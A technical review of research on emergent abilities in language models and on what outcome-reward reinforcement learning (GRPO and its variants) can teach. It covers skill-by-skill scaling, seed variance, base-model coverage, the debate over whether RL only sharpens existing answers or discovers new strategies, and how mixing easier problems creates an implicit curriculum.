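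Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the right answer improved even among small models whose accuracy was flat. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks with no chain of steps to get right. That explanation also doesn't show why performance on the intermediate steps would suddenly rise above chance.

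Later work has confirmed that some jumps remain when performance is scored differently. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, French-to-English translation and transcription from the phonetic alphabet as examples. It also criticises the numerical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps across BIG-Bench. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get 8.5 on that test, far below the threshold of 100, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using continuous scores such as the probability of the right option. Performance still began to improve only once the model's loss on ordinary text fell below a certain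 level.

When an all-or-nothing test score explains a sudden jump in ability, the early parts of the skill were both measurable and useful in training, because the loss on text counts each written-out step separately. This argument doesn't apply to RL with an outcome reward, where the training signal is itself all-or-nothing.

### Many sudden skills, one smooth curve

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows or trains for longer, usually along a power law, even though some abilities appear abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the smooth curve is the sum of many sudden drops. In this account, prediction depends on many separate skills that a model either has or lacks, and the model learns the skills needed most often first.

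They built a task called multitask sparse parity, where this is true by design. It consists of 500 parity problems. Part of the input shows which problem applies, and the answer is the parity of three particular bits out of 100. The i-th most common problem appears in proportion to 1/i^1.4, so the tenth is about 4 percent as common as the first. The loss on each problem plateaued and then dropped suddenly, at different times for different problems, and the average over all 500 fell smoothly.

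The power law comes from adding up skill frequencies. Suppose the list of skills is endless and a model has learned the n most common ones. The loss it can still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it hasn't learned, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.4. Halving that loss takes about 5.7 times as many skills. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, it also takes about 11 times as many training steps. Each new skill appears suddenly but lowers the average loss only slightly, and these reductions shrink in a regular way.

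Each of the sudden drops can itself be gradual underneath. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, modelled a skill's strength as a product of two adjustable weights. The strength, as a fraction of its final value, then follows an S-shaped curve:

strength = 1 / (1 + (1/r − 1)e^(−cpt)),

where r is the starting strength, p the skill's frequency, t the training time and c a constant. From a start of 0.1 percent, it takes slightly longer to reach 10 percent than to go from there to 90 percent. A skill half as common goes through the same curve at half the speed. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, show that the delay disappears if a single weight replaces the product.

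In this model, even a very weak skill is slightly useful. At 1 percent strength, it has already reduced the squared error on that skill by about 2 percent. But the 2024 model has the parity functions built in and only has to strengthen them, whereas a real network has to learn which bits matter. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues represented this extra difficulty with a single constant, which they set by observing a two-layer network learn one skill. The model then predicted fairly well when a similar network would learn each of five skills, but this does not show that a half-learned parity function is useful.

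It is less clear how well the skill-by-skill account describes language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, each of which helps a little. If so, having only some of the relevant skills still helps a model predict most tokens. The evidence also fits the possibility that skills are not separate units. Even on multitask sparse parity, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the measured power laws did not exactly match the predicted ones and depended on the training algorithm's settings.

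### Same training, different outcomes

Most charts of ability against model size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models of each size that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and another that mostly failed.

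Strict scoring doesn't explain the split, because Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any single token of the right answer. The share of runs that succeeded changed gradually with model size. Suppose that share is 30 percent at one size and 60 percent at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size could easily see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and conclude that the ability requires the larger model.

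There was also a real threshold. No transformer with fewer than three layers succeeded at the longer additions, and the successful group appeared abruptly once the models had enough layers. But the jump in a chart of typical runs comes well above that minimum, at the size where most runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in larger models. Training these from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 language models, reset the final layers to random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most of 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model could not answer in the required format. With 10 percent, some runs could and others scored near zero. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around chance or better. A model three times as large learned the format reliably from the 10 percent mixture.

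Baherwani and colleagues saw the same randomness in the timing of abilities. They studied Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size using different random seeds. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at widely different points in training and never appeared in some of the smaller models. All ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

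These results complicate both sides of the dispute over emergence. A single run can make a real jump in ability even when the average across runs rises smoothly, because the average reflects the changing share of runs that succeed. A smooth average is therefore not evidence that any one model learned gradually, or that having half of the skill was useful to it. To find out, researchers need to track the parts of the skill within a single run.

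### Forecasting a jump

Howe (2026), an independent researcher, did this for induction heads in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with different seeds on an artificial language in which stretches of text repeat. The ability to copy repeated text appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, the previous-token head passed a fixed strength before the ability appeared, typically 975 steps earlier, and the runs passed that threshold in almost exactly the order in which they acquired the ability. The training loss predicted this order equally well, but only about 50 steps in advance.

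Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new runs. The rule predicted a 300-step window for each jump, and the jump fell inside that window in 10 out of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 out of 10 runs on a different artificial language. The fixed delay of 975 steps did not hold when the training settings changed, since halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the warning and the jump. A proportional rule worked better, with the warning typically coming about 84 percent of the way to the jump across 80 runs.

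Unlike the measures for modular addition, this warning came before the outcome was known, but it relied on earlier research that had identified the previous-token head as part of the mechanism. Researchers have not identified such parts for most abilities of large models.

To check for false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could never learn to copy. Ten of them were trained on the same language without any repetition. The previous-token head never formed in these networks, because the current token alone was enough to predict the next one as well as possible. The head grew only where it could eventually work with an induction head. This fits the product account, in which training weakly reinforces a part through its unfinished partners.

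Howe then designed a second language in which the previous token helped to predict the next one directly. The head formed in all ten runs where copying was impossible, sometimes within 650 steps. Its growth was easy to measure and helped the model predict the next token, but it did not mean that copying would follow. To avoid these false alarms, Howe had to wait until the head had formed and the model had also begun to do slightly better on repeated text.

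Public language models show the same order of events. In an early checkpoint of OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the previous-token head had formed but the model could not yet copy repeated text. Natural text is probably closer to Howe's second language, because the last two words usually predict the next word better than the last word alone. If so, the previous-token head in a real language model improves its predictions before any induction head exists, contrary to what Singh and colleagues presumed.

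## What does outcome reward reinforce when success is rare?

Unlike the loss on text, an outcome reward gives an attempt with nine correct steps out of ten the same score of 0 as an attempt with none. In the earlier two-part example, nearly all of the push toward the right method came from the one attempt in 10,000 where everything worked. What RL reinforces therefore depends on which of the model's attempts happen to succeed.

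### How GRPO compares attempts

Most research on this question uses GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to predict the model's reward and measures each attempt against that prediction. GRPO measures each attempt against the group's mean reward instead, so it doesn't need the extra network.

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward across the eight attempts is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.6. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the useless steps in a correct attempt.

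Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that these advantages add up to a simple rule. If k of the G attempts in a group are right, then

update = √(k(G − k))/G × (average direction of the right attempts − average direction of the wrong attempts),

where an attempt's direction is the change in the weights that would make it more likely. The factor in front is the standard deviation. It is 0.43 for two right attempts out of eight, reaches its maximum of 0.5 for four out of eight, and is zero for none or all eight. A group in which every attempt fails therefore teaches nothing, however close some attempts came, because there is no right attempt to move toward. A group in which every attempt succeeds teaches nothing either.

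Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight attempts, this is less than 1 percent when p is 0.5, but 66 percent when p is 0.05 and 92 percent when p is 0.01. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates.

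*DAPO* (2025), a popular variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and samples more problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. This makes each update more informative, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it does little for hard problems, because their groups are the most likely to be discarded. The alternative is to keep trying the same problem until the model has both succeeded and failed at least once. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), if each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, which is 3 for p = 0.5, about 100 for p = 0.01 and about 10,000 for p = 0.0001.

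### A puzzle world with a rare right action

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a small world of text puzzles to find out how many successes training needs before a rare action becomes common. They trained language models from scratch only on games from this world, so they knew exactly what habits the base models had learned.

In each game, one to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block a room's exit. Two tools lie next to each obstacle. The usual tool for a chest is a key, which works 80 percent of the time. But some locks have changed, and only the other tool, such as a hammer, works on those. The game responds with the word "nothing" whenever a key fails, so a single failure could be bad luck. The reward is 1 for leaving the room within a limited number of moves and 0 otherwise.

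If 5 percent of locks have changed, the probability that a lock has changed after the key has failed k times is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k).

This probability rises from 21 percent after one failure to 57 percent after two. If the player then has one try left, the hammer would win 57 percent of the time and the key 35 percent, so the player should switch to the hammer.

The base models first learned from 9 million games by a scripted player who switched tools with these probabilities. They copied the player closely, choosing the hammer 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two. RL then moved both figures toward the better choice, to 10 percent and 77 percent. Although most winning games used the familiar key, RL did not simply make the models use the key more and the hammer less.

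To make the right action rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added games by another scripted player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. Depending on the mixture, the base model's training games showed a switch after two failures in anywhere from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They trained ten base models at each of seven levels of rarity and ran RL on each model with three group sizes (4, 16 and 64), for a total of 210 runs of 102,400 attempts each.

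The researchers tested every run on nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. They counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 5 percentage points. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine and 19 fell in between. Of the 30 runs whose base model had seen the switch most often, 21 learned more than half of the rules. None of the 90 runs whose base model had seen it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer did so.

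In those 90 runs, RL also removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the base model had given the hammer, although the hammer was the better choice. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the key usually works, so using it kept earning rewards. An outcome reward can thus weaken the beginnings of a useful skill if the model succeeds often enough without it.

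When a model did learn the skill, it applied it well beyond the cases that had earned rewards. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching to the hammer on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Training had apparently strengthened a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. All the rules share this pattern, so a success on any of them could strengthen the habit. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not look inside the models to confirm this explanation.

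### Counting successful groups

Near the boundary, runs with the same settings often ended differently. The expected number of successful groups in a run, which the researchers could calculate before RL began, predicted how often these runs would take off. For each problem, they calculated the probability q that one attempt by the base model would switch at the right time and win. A group of N attempts is successful if it contains at least one such win, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number.

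Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used 400 runs to fit the probability that a run took off against its expected number of successful groups. The fitted probability was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

Suppose 5 percent of problems can be solved only with the new action, and the base model solves those problems in 2 percent of attempts. A run of 102,400 attempts would include 5,120 attempts at them, of which about 102 would succeed, whatever the group size. The number of successful groups, however, would depend on the group size.

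| Group size | Groups on the relevant problems | Chance of at least one win in a group | Expected successful groups | Chance that the run takes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 8% | 99 | 96% |
| 16 | 320 | 28% | 88 | 93% |
| 64 | 80 | 73% | 58 | 76% |
| 256 | 20 | 99% | 20 | 25% |

With groups of 256, almost every relevant group succeeds, but there are only 20 of them. The last column uses the curve from the puzzle world, so it would not apply to a different task. If the action led to success only 0.02 percent of the time, every group size in the table would give about one successful group, so changing the group size would hardly help. The run would need about 35 times as many attempts for even odds.

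The experiments showed the same pattern. On the same budget, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues attribute this to a second win in a group adding little, because the group's update already points toward the hammer. The formula does not obviously support this explanation. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so five wins in a group of 256 produce an update almost five times as large as one win does. The number of groups predicts the results better than the number of winning attempts, but it is still unclear why.

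More training made some actions learnable that had seemed out of reach. At the level where the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, no run took off on the original budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times the budget, close to the predicted 15.1. Repeating problems also helped. With groups of 256, only 1 of 10 runs took off when trained on 400 problems once, while all 10 did when trained on them eight times, which also meant eight times as many attempts. Restarting hurt because it discarded a run's progress. When one budget was split into eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 base models ever took off, compared with 9 of 10 for a single long run.

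Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated the main tests under twelve changes to the training method, such as other learning rates and model sizes. The count of successful groups remained the best predictor each time, but the number needed varied, with lower learning rates requiring two to three times as many. The threshold of 35 is therefore specific to this world and this method, and the fitted curve failed to predict results for settings outside the range already tried. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and every run used some form of GRPO. OLMo-3-7B, a public language model of ordinary size, could not play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to run RL on it.

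### What the base model has to cover

Theorists describe the same dependence on the base model as coverage, which is roughly how much probability the base model already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of (probability of an answer under the ideal model) / (probability of that answer under the base model).

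The maximum is over all prompts and answers. If the ideal model would give a certain proof half the time and the base model gives it once in 100,000 attempts, the ratio for that proof is 50,000. C is roughly the number of answers the base model would have to generate before producing a good one by chance.

Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that works by sampling from the model needs at least about min(C, e^(R/β)) samples in the worst case. Here R is the largest possible reward, and β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the base model. When the penalty is weak, e^(R/β) is large, so the minimum is about C. Far fewer answers may need grading, because an algorithm can choose the informative ones to grade. Poor coverage therefore requires more computation, but not necessarily much more feedback. The proof covers a simplified model in which training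 adjusts only how fixed features combine.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask where coverage comes from. They measure it with the coverage profile, the share of answers drawn from the training data's distribution that the model gives a probability at least N times lower than that distribution does. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best one. They say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary" for GRPO.

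They also prove that ordinary training on text tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss on whole answers. But the loss is an imperfect guide to coverage, since in one experiment on paths through graphs it kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse.

This suggests that training on text can teach a base model the parts of a skill long before the model can reliably combine them. The model then has a small chance of producing a complete solution, which outcome reward can reinforce.

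### The case that RL only sharpens

RL depends so heavily on what the base model can already do that it may never add anything new. On this view, which researchers call sharpening, RL makes good answers more frequent, but the base model could have produced them all. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL only sharpens, the trained model should do better than the base model at pass@1 but no better at pass@k for large k.

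*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on maths, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explained little of this, since for 24 of 25 very hard problems that one base model had solved in a set of grade-school maths, at least one answer had correct reasoning.

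Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned quite high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. Training on a stronger model's answers did raise pass@k at every k, which fits the idea that fixed data can supply solutions the model rarely finds by itself.

Training can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@k. For example, a model that solves each of two problems in 10 percent of attempts will almost certainly solve both if it gets 100 attempts at each. If RL raises its success rate to 100 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises from 10 to 50 percent, but pass@100 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent.

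Zeng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in models that use tools over several steps, in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*. The base and released versions of Google's Gemma-4-31B made 128 attempts at each task in a simulated online shop. The released version solved 26 percent of the tasks on every attempt, while the base model solved no task every time. But the share of tasks never solved also grew, from 12 percent for the base model to 44 percent for the released version. RL may not account for the whole change, because the base models used a simple scaffold that helped them call tools, and the released versions had also gone through other kinds of training.

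In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied style as well as accuracy by training small models from scratch on maths solutions in several recognisable formats, some written as code and others in ordinary language. After RL, the models wrote almost entirely in one of these formats. In one case, the switch took less than one pass through the training problems and brought the largest gain in accuracy, while pass@64 later fell slightly. RL usually favoured the format in which the base model was most accurate, but in one mixture it settled on a less accurate format and performance suffered. These results show that RL can make a model's output less varied, but a change of format is weak evidence of whether the model has learned a new skill.

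The total number of questions a model solves can hide gains that larger losses cancel out. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models question by question, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question in its main tests. One small model with unusually long RL training solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Most of its improvement was in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, its first attempt was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

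Even thousands of failures do not prove that a model is incapable of solving a problem. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still plausibly have a true success rate as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a run with 1,000 groups of 16 attempts would produce about 46 successful groups on average, which would give better than even odds in the puzzle world. Pass@k tests one problem at a time, whereas RL can build up a shared skill from rare successes on many problems.

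### The case for discovery

Several studies, however, report that RL raised pass@k as well as pass@1. They differ in how thoroughly they searched for solutions in the base model.

*KARL* (2026), a study of models that search through documents, reports that its trained model did better in two attempts than the starting model did in sixteen. Of the questions that the starting model had failed 16 times, the trained model solved 37 percent at least once. This is a large practical gain but weak evidence that RL taught the model to solve questions it never could before. A model that solves a question 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the starting model could probably have solved some of these questions with more attempts.

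Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suspected that training on worked solutions before RL was causing the narrowing. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on text and applied RL to copies saved at different points. Applying RL directly to these copies raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school maths. When the model first trained on worked solutions, RL still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. For some of the earliest copies, RL worked with some random seeds and failed with others, much like the runs in the puzzle world. But Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their maths tests and still saw narrowing, often at more than 32 attempts. Training on worked solutions first may therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

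Whether outcome rewards cause narrowing also depends on the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different objective, which raised pass@k above the base model's in most of its tests, even at very large k. However, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cautions that a higher pass@k does not prove that a model has found a strategy outside the base model's range.

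To show that, researchers need to know what the base model learned and be able to check each step of its answers. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, met both conditions by training a small language model on string puzzles. For example, the rules let the model replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The base model practised these replacements one at a time. RL then gave it a reward of 1 for reducing a longer string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the one-at-a-time solution was too long to fit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

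On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The reward did not depend on whether the intermediate steps were valid, but when the researchers checked those steps, they found that RL increasingly favoured real shortcuts over false ones. The model improved first at single replacements and only later at shortcuts. This order probably depended on the training mixture, since 60 percent of the problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts.

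Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a public language model, to simplify logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time. At four levels of difficulty where that approach took too long, the model rarely found a solution even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut, and the model could also apply a type of shortcut that the training problems had never required.

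These are the clearest signs so far that an outcome reward can build a strategy the base model practically never completes, but the base model still had to have suitable parts of that strategy. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the small model had seen replacements that shorten a string, and how often it had seen several in a row. Seeing more of them did not help much if they were scattered. RL reliably found shortcuts only when the base model had already seen these replacements in a row.

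## Can easier tasks lead training to skills that never succeed at first?

A model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Yet in the string puzzles of Abdulsalam and colleagues, after RL, the model solved problems at levels where the base model had failed every time. Most of the training problems were easier, and the model improved on those first, which may have made the harder ones learnable.

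### A graph search that never succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this idea on a search task. Several branches, each a chain of numbered nodes, meet at a central node. The prompt lists which nodes are connected and names the end of one branch, and the model must write out the path from the centre to that end. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small public language model, never produced a correct path on this version during RL. A model that could follow a branch without error would be right about one time in ten by picking a branch at random, so choosing the right branch was not this model's only problem.

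Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on the hard graphs:

- Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of the rewards.
- VinePPO scores each step of an attempt. It runs fresh attempts from just before and just after the step and rewards the change in their success rate.
- Progress Rewards does the same, but a different model, called the prover, completes the attempts.
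- Best-of-N fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which encourages variety.

All four methods solved graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20 percent, but their success rate stayed at zero on the hard graphs.

VinePPO failed because it credits each step by comparing the success rates of fresh attempts started before and after it. If none of those attempts succeeds, the difference is zero and the step gets no credit. The method can divide the credit for a success among steps, but only if some attempts already succeed.

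The failure of Progress Rewards is more surprising, because Prakash and Buvanesh also tried provers that could do the task. With one that solved about 65 percent of the hard graphs, about half of the steps received a nonzero advantage. The model still learned nothing useful, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the prover was too different from the model, since a step that helps a capable prover may not help a model that cannot finish the path. Best-of-N training also produced repetitive text. When failure is almost certain, its formula gives failed attempts very large weights, which push the model away from what it has just written.

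Adding easier problems worked without any change to the algorithm. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, a model trained with plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs too. But adding some other kinds of easier graphs did not help.

| Easier graphs mixed with the hard ones | What the model did | Hard graphs solved? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | learned a search that also worked on larger graphs | yes |
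| 2 branches of 5 nodes | often explored only two branches, then answered | no |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | looked up the answer in the list of connections | no |
| all three kinds | learned to solve every kind in the mixture | yes |

In both failed mixtures, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Graphs with two branches reward a habit of checking two branches, which solves the easy graphs but fails on the hard ones. To help, an easier problem therefore has to require the method that the harder problem needs. Including every available difficulty removed the need to guess which graphs would help.

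The prover that solved 65 percent of the hard graphs had trained only on easier ones, with five branches of five nodes. So it had learned most of the method before earning any reward on a hard graph. Training on both kinds raised the success rate on hard graphs to about 85 percent.

These results come from one small model and one artificial task, with groups of only five attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh trained the slower step-scoring methods for about five times as long as the others, but much more training might still have produced a first success. The experiment also did not test partial rewards for partly correct paths.

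### How short problems make longer ones learnable

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out mathematically how easier problems can lead training to skills that never succeed at first. A curriculum is a planned order of training from easy to hard. They call theirs implicit because the training data mix all difficulties from the start, and the order emerges without anyone planning it.

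In their task, the model gets a starting state and a list of L moves, and must work out the final state. It already knows how to apply any single move, but it has to learn which move in the prompt belongs to which step. The reward is 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise.

Let Δ be the probability of the right next state at one step, minus the probability of any particular unrelated state. Huang and colleagues prove that, once the model prefers the right move clearly enough,

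success rate ≈ Δ^L, apart from lucky guesses

push toward finding the right move ∝ Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

The factor Δ^L is tiny when the model is unreliable and the problem is long. The factor 1 − Δ shrinks as the model has fewer errors left to correct. The table shows the size of the push for three problem lengths, assuming the same Δ for each.

| Δ | Push from 5-move problems | Push from 15-move problems | Push from 45-move problems |
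|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | about 10^−14 |
| 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At Δ = 0.5, a model trained only on 45-move problems would get essentially no useful signal. It would occasionally reach the right final state by luck, but those successes would provide almost no information about which steps were right. Adding 5-move problems lets the model improve at finding the right move, and it uses the same weights for problems of every length. Once Δ reaches 0.9, the 15-move problems provide a slightly stronger signal than the 5-move ones did at Δ = 0.5. The signal from problems of length L is strongest at Δ = L/(L + 1), which is 0.83 for 5 moves, 0.94 for 15 and 0.98 for 45. As the signal from shorter problems fades, longer ones therefore provide much of the signal instead, which Huang and colleagues call a relay.

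The staircase functions in supervised learning work in a similar way. The difference is that each new term in a staircase function adds a new variable, while the longer problem here requires using the same ability more times and more reliably.

### Why a gap in difficulty causes a plateau

The relay is harder than the table suggests, because Δ is lower for longer problems. The model divides its attention among all the moves in the prompt. If it weights the right move nine times as heavily as each of the others, that move gets 69 percent of the attention among 5 moves, 50 percent among 10, and less than 2 percent among 500. To give the right move half of the attention among 500, the model must weight it about 500 times as heavily as each other move. With that weighting, the right move gets over 99 percent of the attention in a 5-move problem, so the model hardly ever makes a mistake and the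 short problems provide almost no training signal.

Training on 5-move and 500-move problems therefore stalls. The model already solves almost all the 5-move problems, but its rare errors on them still sharpen its attention very slowly. Eventually the 500-move problems become learnable, and the success rate on them rises quickly because the model is already close to reliable. If the mixture also includes 10-move problems, these start to contribute while the model still has plenty of errors to correct on the 5-move ones.

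The main theorems say how long the model waits between mastering one length, defined as 99 percent success, and reaching 1 percent success on the next. Let d be the number of possible states, R the ratio between neighbouring lengths, and C the shortest length in the mixture. Leaving out factors that are the same in both cases, the wait is

- about d^(C − 1) if R grows with d, so that the gaps become very large
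- at most about d^(RC/(R + C) − 1) if R stays fixed at 2 or more.

For C = 10, a very large gap gives a wait of about d^9. The upper limit on the wait is d^0.67 if each length is twice the one before, d^1.3 if it is three times as long, and d^4 if it is ten times as long. With 100 states, d^0.67 is about 22, while d^9 is a billion billion. Doubling the length each time requires more stages, but their number grows only logarithmically, so the total time is still far shorter.

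The theorems hold under strict assumptions:

- The order of the moves matters, and exactly one move leads from any state to any other. Applying the moves in the wrong order almost never gives the right final state.
- The model has a single attention layer that starts with no preferences, and its ability to apply one move is fixed.
- Training draws equally from all the lengths in the mixture, and the model can learn the shortest length without help.
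- Each update uses the exact average gradient, with no sampling noise.
- The results describe what happens as the number of states becomes very large.

The assumption of exact gradients matters for the plateau because, with GRPO, a model that has nearly mastered the short problems keeps making slow progress only through its occasional failures. Training on worked answers removes the barrier in this setting because each step gets its own correction. Huang and colleagues prove that supervised training on such answers can teach a model to solve much longer problems without a mixture of lengths.

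They also tested a version of the task with 96 states. When trained on problems of 5, 15 and 45 moves together, the model progressed from one length to the next with short plateaus. When trained on problems of 5 and 35 moves, it learned the short ones but stayed near zero on the long ones until the run ended. The second run shows the predicted plateau but not the sudden rise after it.

Tests on multiplication with public language models gave similar results. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned three-digit or four-digit multiplication within 100 steps, but when it trained only on five-digit problems, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps. In training mixtures with small gaps in length, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length rose quickly soon after accuracy on the previous one had clearly improved. With larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy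 on the middle length took much longer to rise, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero. These experiments vary only the length of the problem, whereas a harder problem in ordinary mathematics may need a fact or method that none of the easier ones contain.

Easier problems also stop helping once the model has mastered them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model to undo a list of arithmetic operations and recover the starting number. The model had nearly perfect accuracy on lists of two to five operations and 39 percent accuracy on lists of six to nine. More RL on the short lists, where the model had little left to learn, lowered its accuracy on the longer lists to 26 percent. RL on the longer lists, which the model could already sometimes solve, raised that accuracy to 96 percent.

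### Practising the parts is not enough

In the theory, RL teaches a model to string together single steps it already knows. Several experiments tested whether language models can learn to combine skills this way.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters. They gave the functions meaningless names so that the model could not guess what they did from the names. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function from worked examples. It then trained with RL either on single functions or on pairs, where it had to apply one function to the output of another. The reward depended only on the final string. Yuan and colleagues tested the model on functions that it had learned from the worked examples but that were not used in RL.

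RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 percent, but accuracy stayed below 25 percent on pairs and near zero on longer combinations. RL on pairs raised accuracy on combinations of three functions from about 5 to 30 percent, and on combinations of four from 1 to 15 percent. The model had therefore learned something about combining functions that applied beyond pairs. After training on pairs, most of its errors came from misapplying a single function rather than from combining functions incorrectly.

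The skill carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but only if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations. Yuan and colleagues also tried ordinary training on the model's own correct answers to the two-function problems, but this hardly improved accuracy on longer combinations.

*OMEGA* (2025) found that training skills separately has the same weakness in mathematics. RL on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 percent, but the models usually failed problems that required both, except in some cases where the skills were closely related.

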